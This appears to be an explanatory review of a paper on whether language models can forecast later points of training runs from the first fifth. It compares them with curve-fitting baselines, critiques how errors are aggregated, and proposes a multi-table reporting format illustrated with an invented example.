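In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, the forecaster sees the first 20% of a training run, along with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts eight later points. The baseline repeats the last observed value. The paper uses a benchmark of 682 runs to compare 11 language models with programs that extrapolate the curve from its numbers alone. It also tests the method on research agents, whose best score so far forms a similar curve.

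| What the forecaster predicts | Skill of the best language model | Skill of a curve-fitting program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss in initial training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Loss in fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs published by the wider community | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Progress of a single research agent | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The forecasts are clearly useful for most training runs, but for single research agents they are no better than repeating the last value. Repeating the last value is easy to beat when a loss falls smoothly, and the curve-fitting program is a harder test. Measured against that program, the best language model's skill in the first row would be only about 0.12, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For reinforcement learning, its skill would be about 0.34, a much more convincing advantage.

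Community runs differ from the others in several ways, including who ran them and how often they recorded results. To find out why forecasts were worse for community runs, the researchers thinned out the well-recorded curves and added comparable noise, in effect testing one suspected cause of a compound shift by itself. This reproduced 95% of the gap between community runs and the others in the error of the best curve that could be fitted afterwards.

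The way the researchers combine runs also affects the skill. They divide each run's error by the reference's error and take the geometric mean of these ratios. In their example, a forecaster has errors of 0.05 and 0.30 on two runs, and the reference has 0.20 on both. The geometric mean gives a skill of 0.39, while adding up the errors first gives 0.125. Squaring the errors before adding them would give −0.16. The geometric mean stops runs with large errors from dominating, but it is a poor choice for an evaluation with few cells, because a single exact forecast would make its ratio zero and the overall skill 1.

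The researchers left out the 17 of 150 reinforcement-learning runs where repeating the last value was exactly right, because the ratio is undefined for those runs. This is hard to avoid with ratios, but it means the score doesn't penalise a forecaster who predicted large changes in them.

One experiment comes close to a factorial test of forecasts. The researchers trained 72 small models, six for each combination of three learning rates, two schedules for lowering the learning rate at the end, and the presence or absence of a code change. The code change took effect only after the part of the run that the forecasters saw. Two language models correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in the code change, whereas picking the run with the lower loss at the time of the forecast was right in 46%. One of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted that the change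 would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. These forecasts of a single change are impressive, but the main results compare pairs that differ in one setting, so they don't show whether the language models could predict an interaction between two.

### A format for reporting the results

A single total score doesn't show whether a forecaster misjudged one axis or a combination of axes, so a report needs several kinds of result. The first is a table giving the forecast, observed rate, number of runs and forecast error for every cell. With 100 runs per cell, the errors in the invented example would have 95% margins of about 8 to 10 percentage points. The report should also list cells without a forecast, because forecasters could otherwise improve their scores by skipping the hard ones.

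The interaction error for each pair of axes comes next, and it is the clearest sign of what the forecaster needs to learn. In the invented example, it is 9.75 points for domain and tools, with a margin of about 6 points, and close to zero for the other pairs.

The report should then give skill at each shift distance, relative to more than one reference. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, a guideline for forecasting disease outbreaks, says researchers should compare their forecasts with a benchmark and justify their choice of benchmark. The table uses the number of changed axes as a simple measure of distance and sums the losses at each distance before dividing.

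| Axes changed (invented example) | Root-mean-square error (points) | Skill against no change | Skill against added losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 1.3 | 0.99 | Not applicable |
| Two | 12.8 | 0.85 | −0.22 |
| Three | 22 | 0.84 | −0.21 |

The forecaster's error grows by 9 points between two and three changes, but skill against "no change" barely falls because that reference forecast's error grows too. Anyone who saw only that skill column would think the forecaster handles large shifts well. Adding the measured losses would have given better forecasts for both two and three changes (last column).

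Finally, a regulator needs a total weighted by expected use, published with the weights. If 70% of use falls in the cell with everything new and the rest is spread evenly over the other cells, the root-mean-square error is 19 points. The average signed error is +16.5 points, so the agent would succeed in about 36% of real tasks when the forecaster had predicted about 53%.
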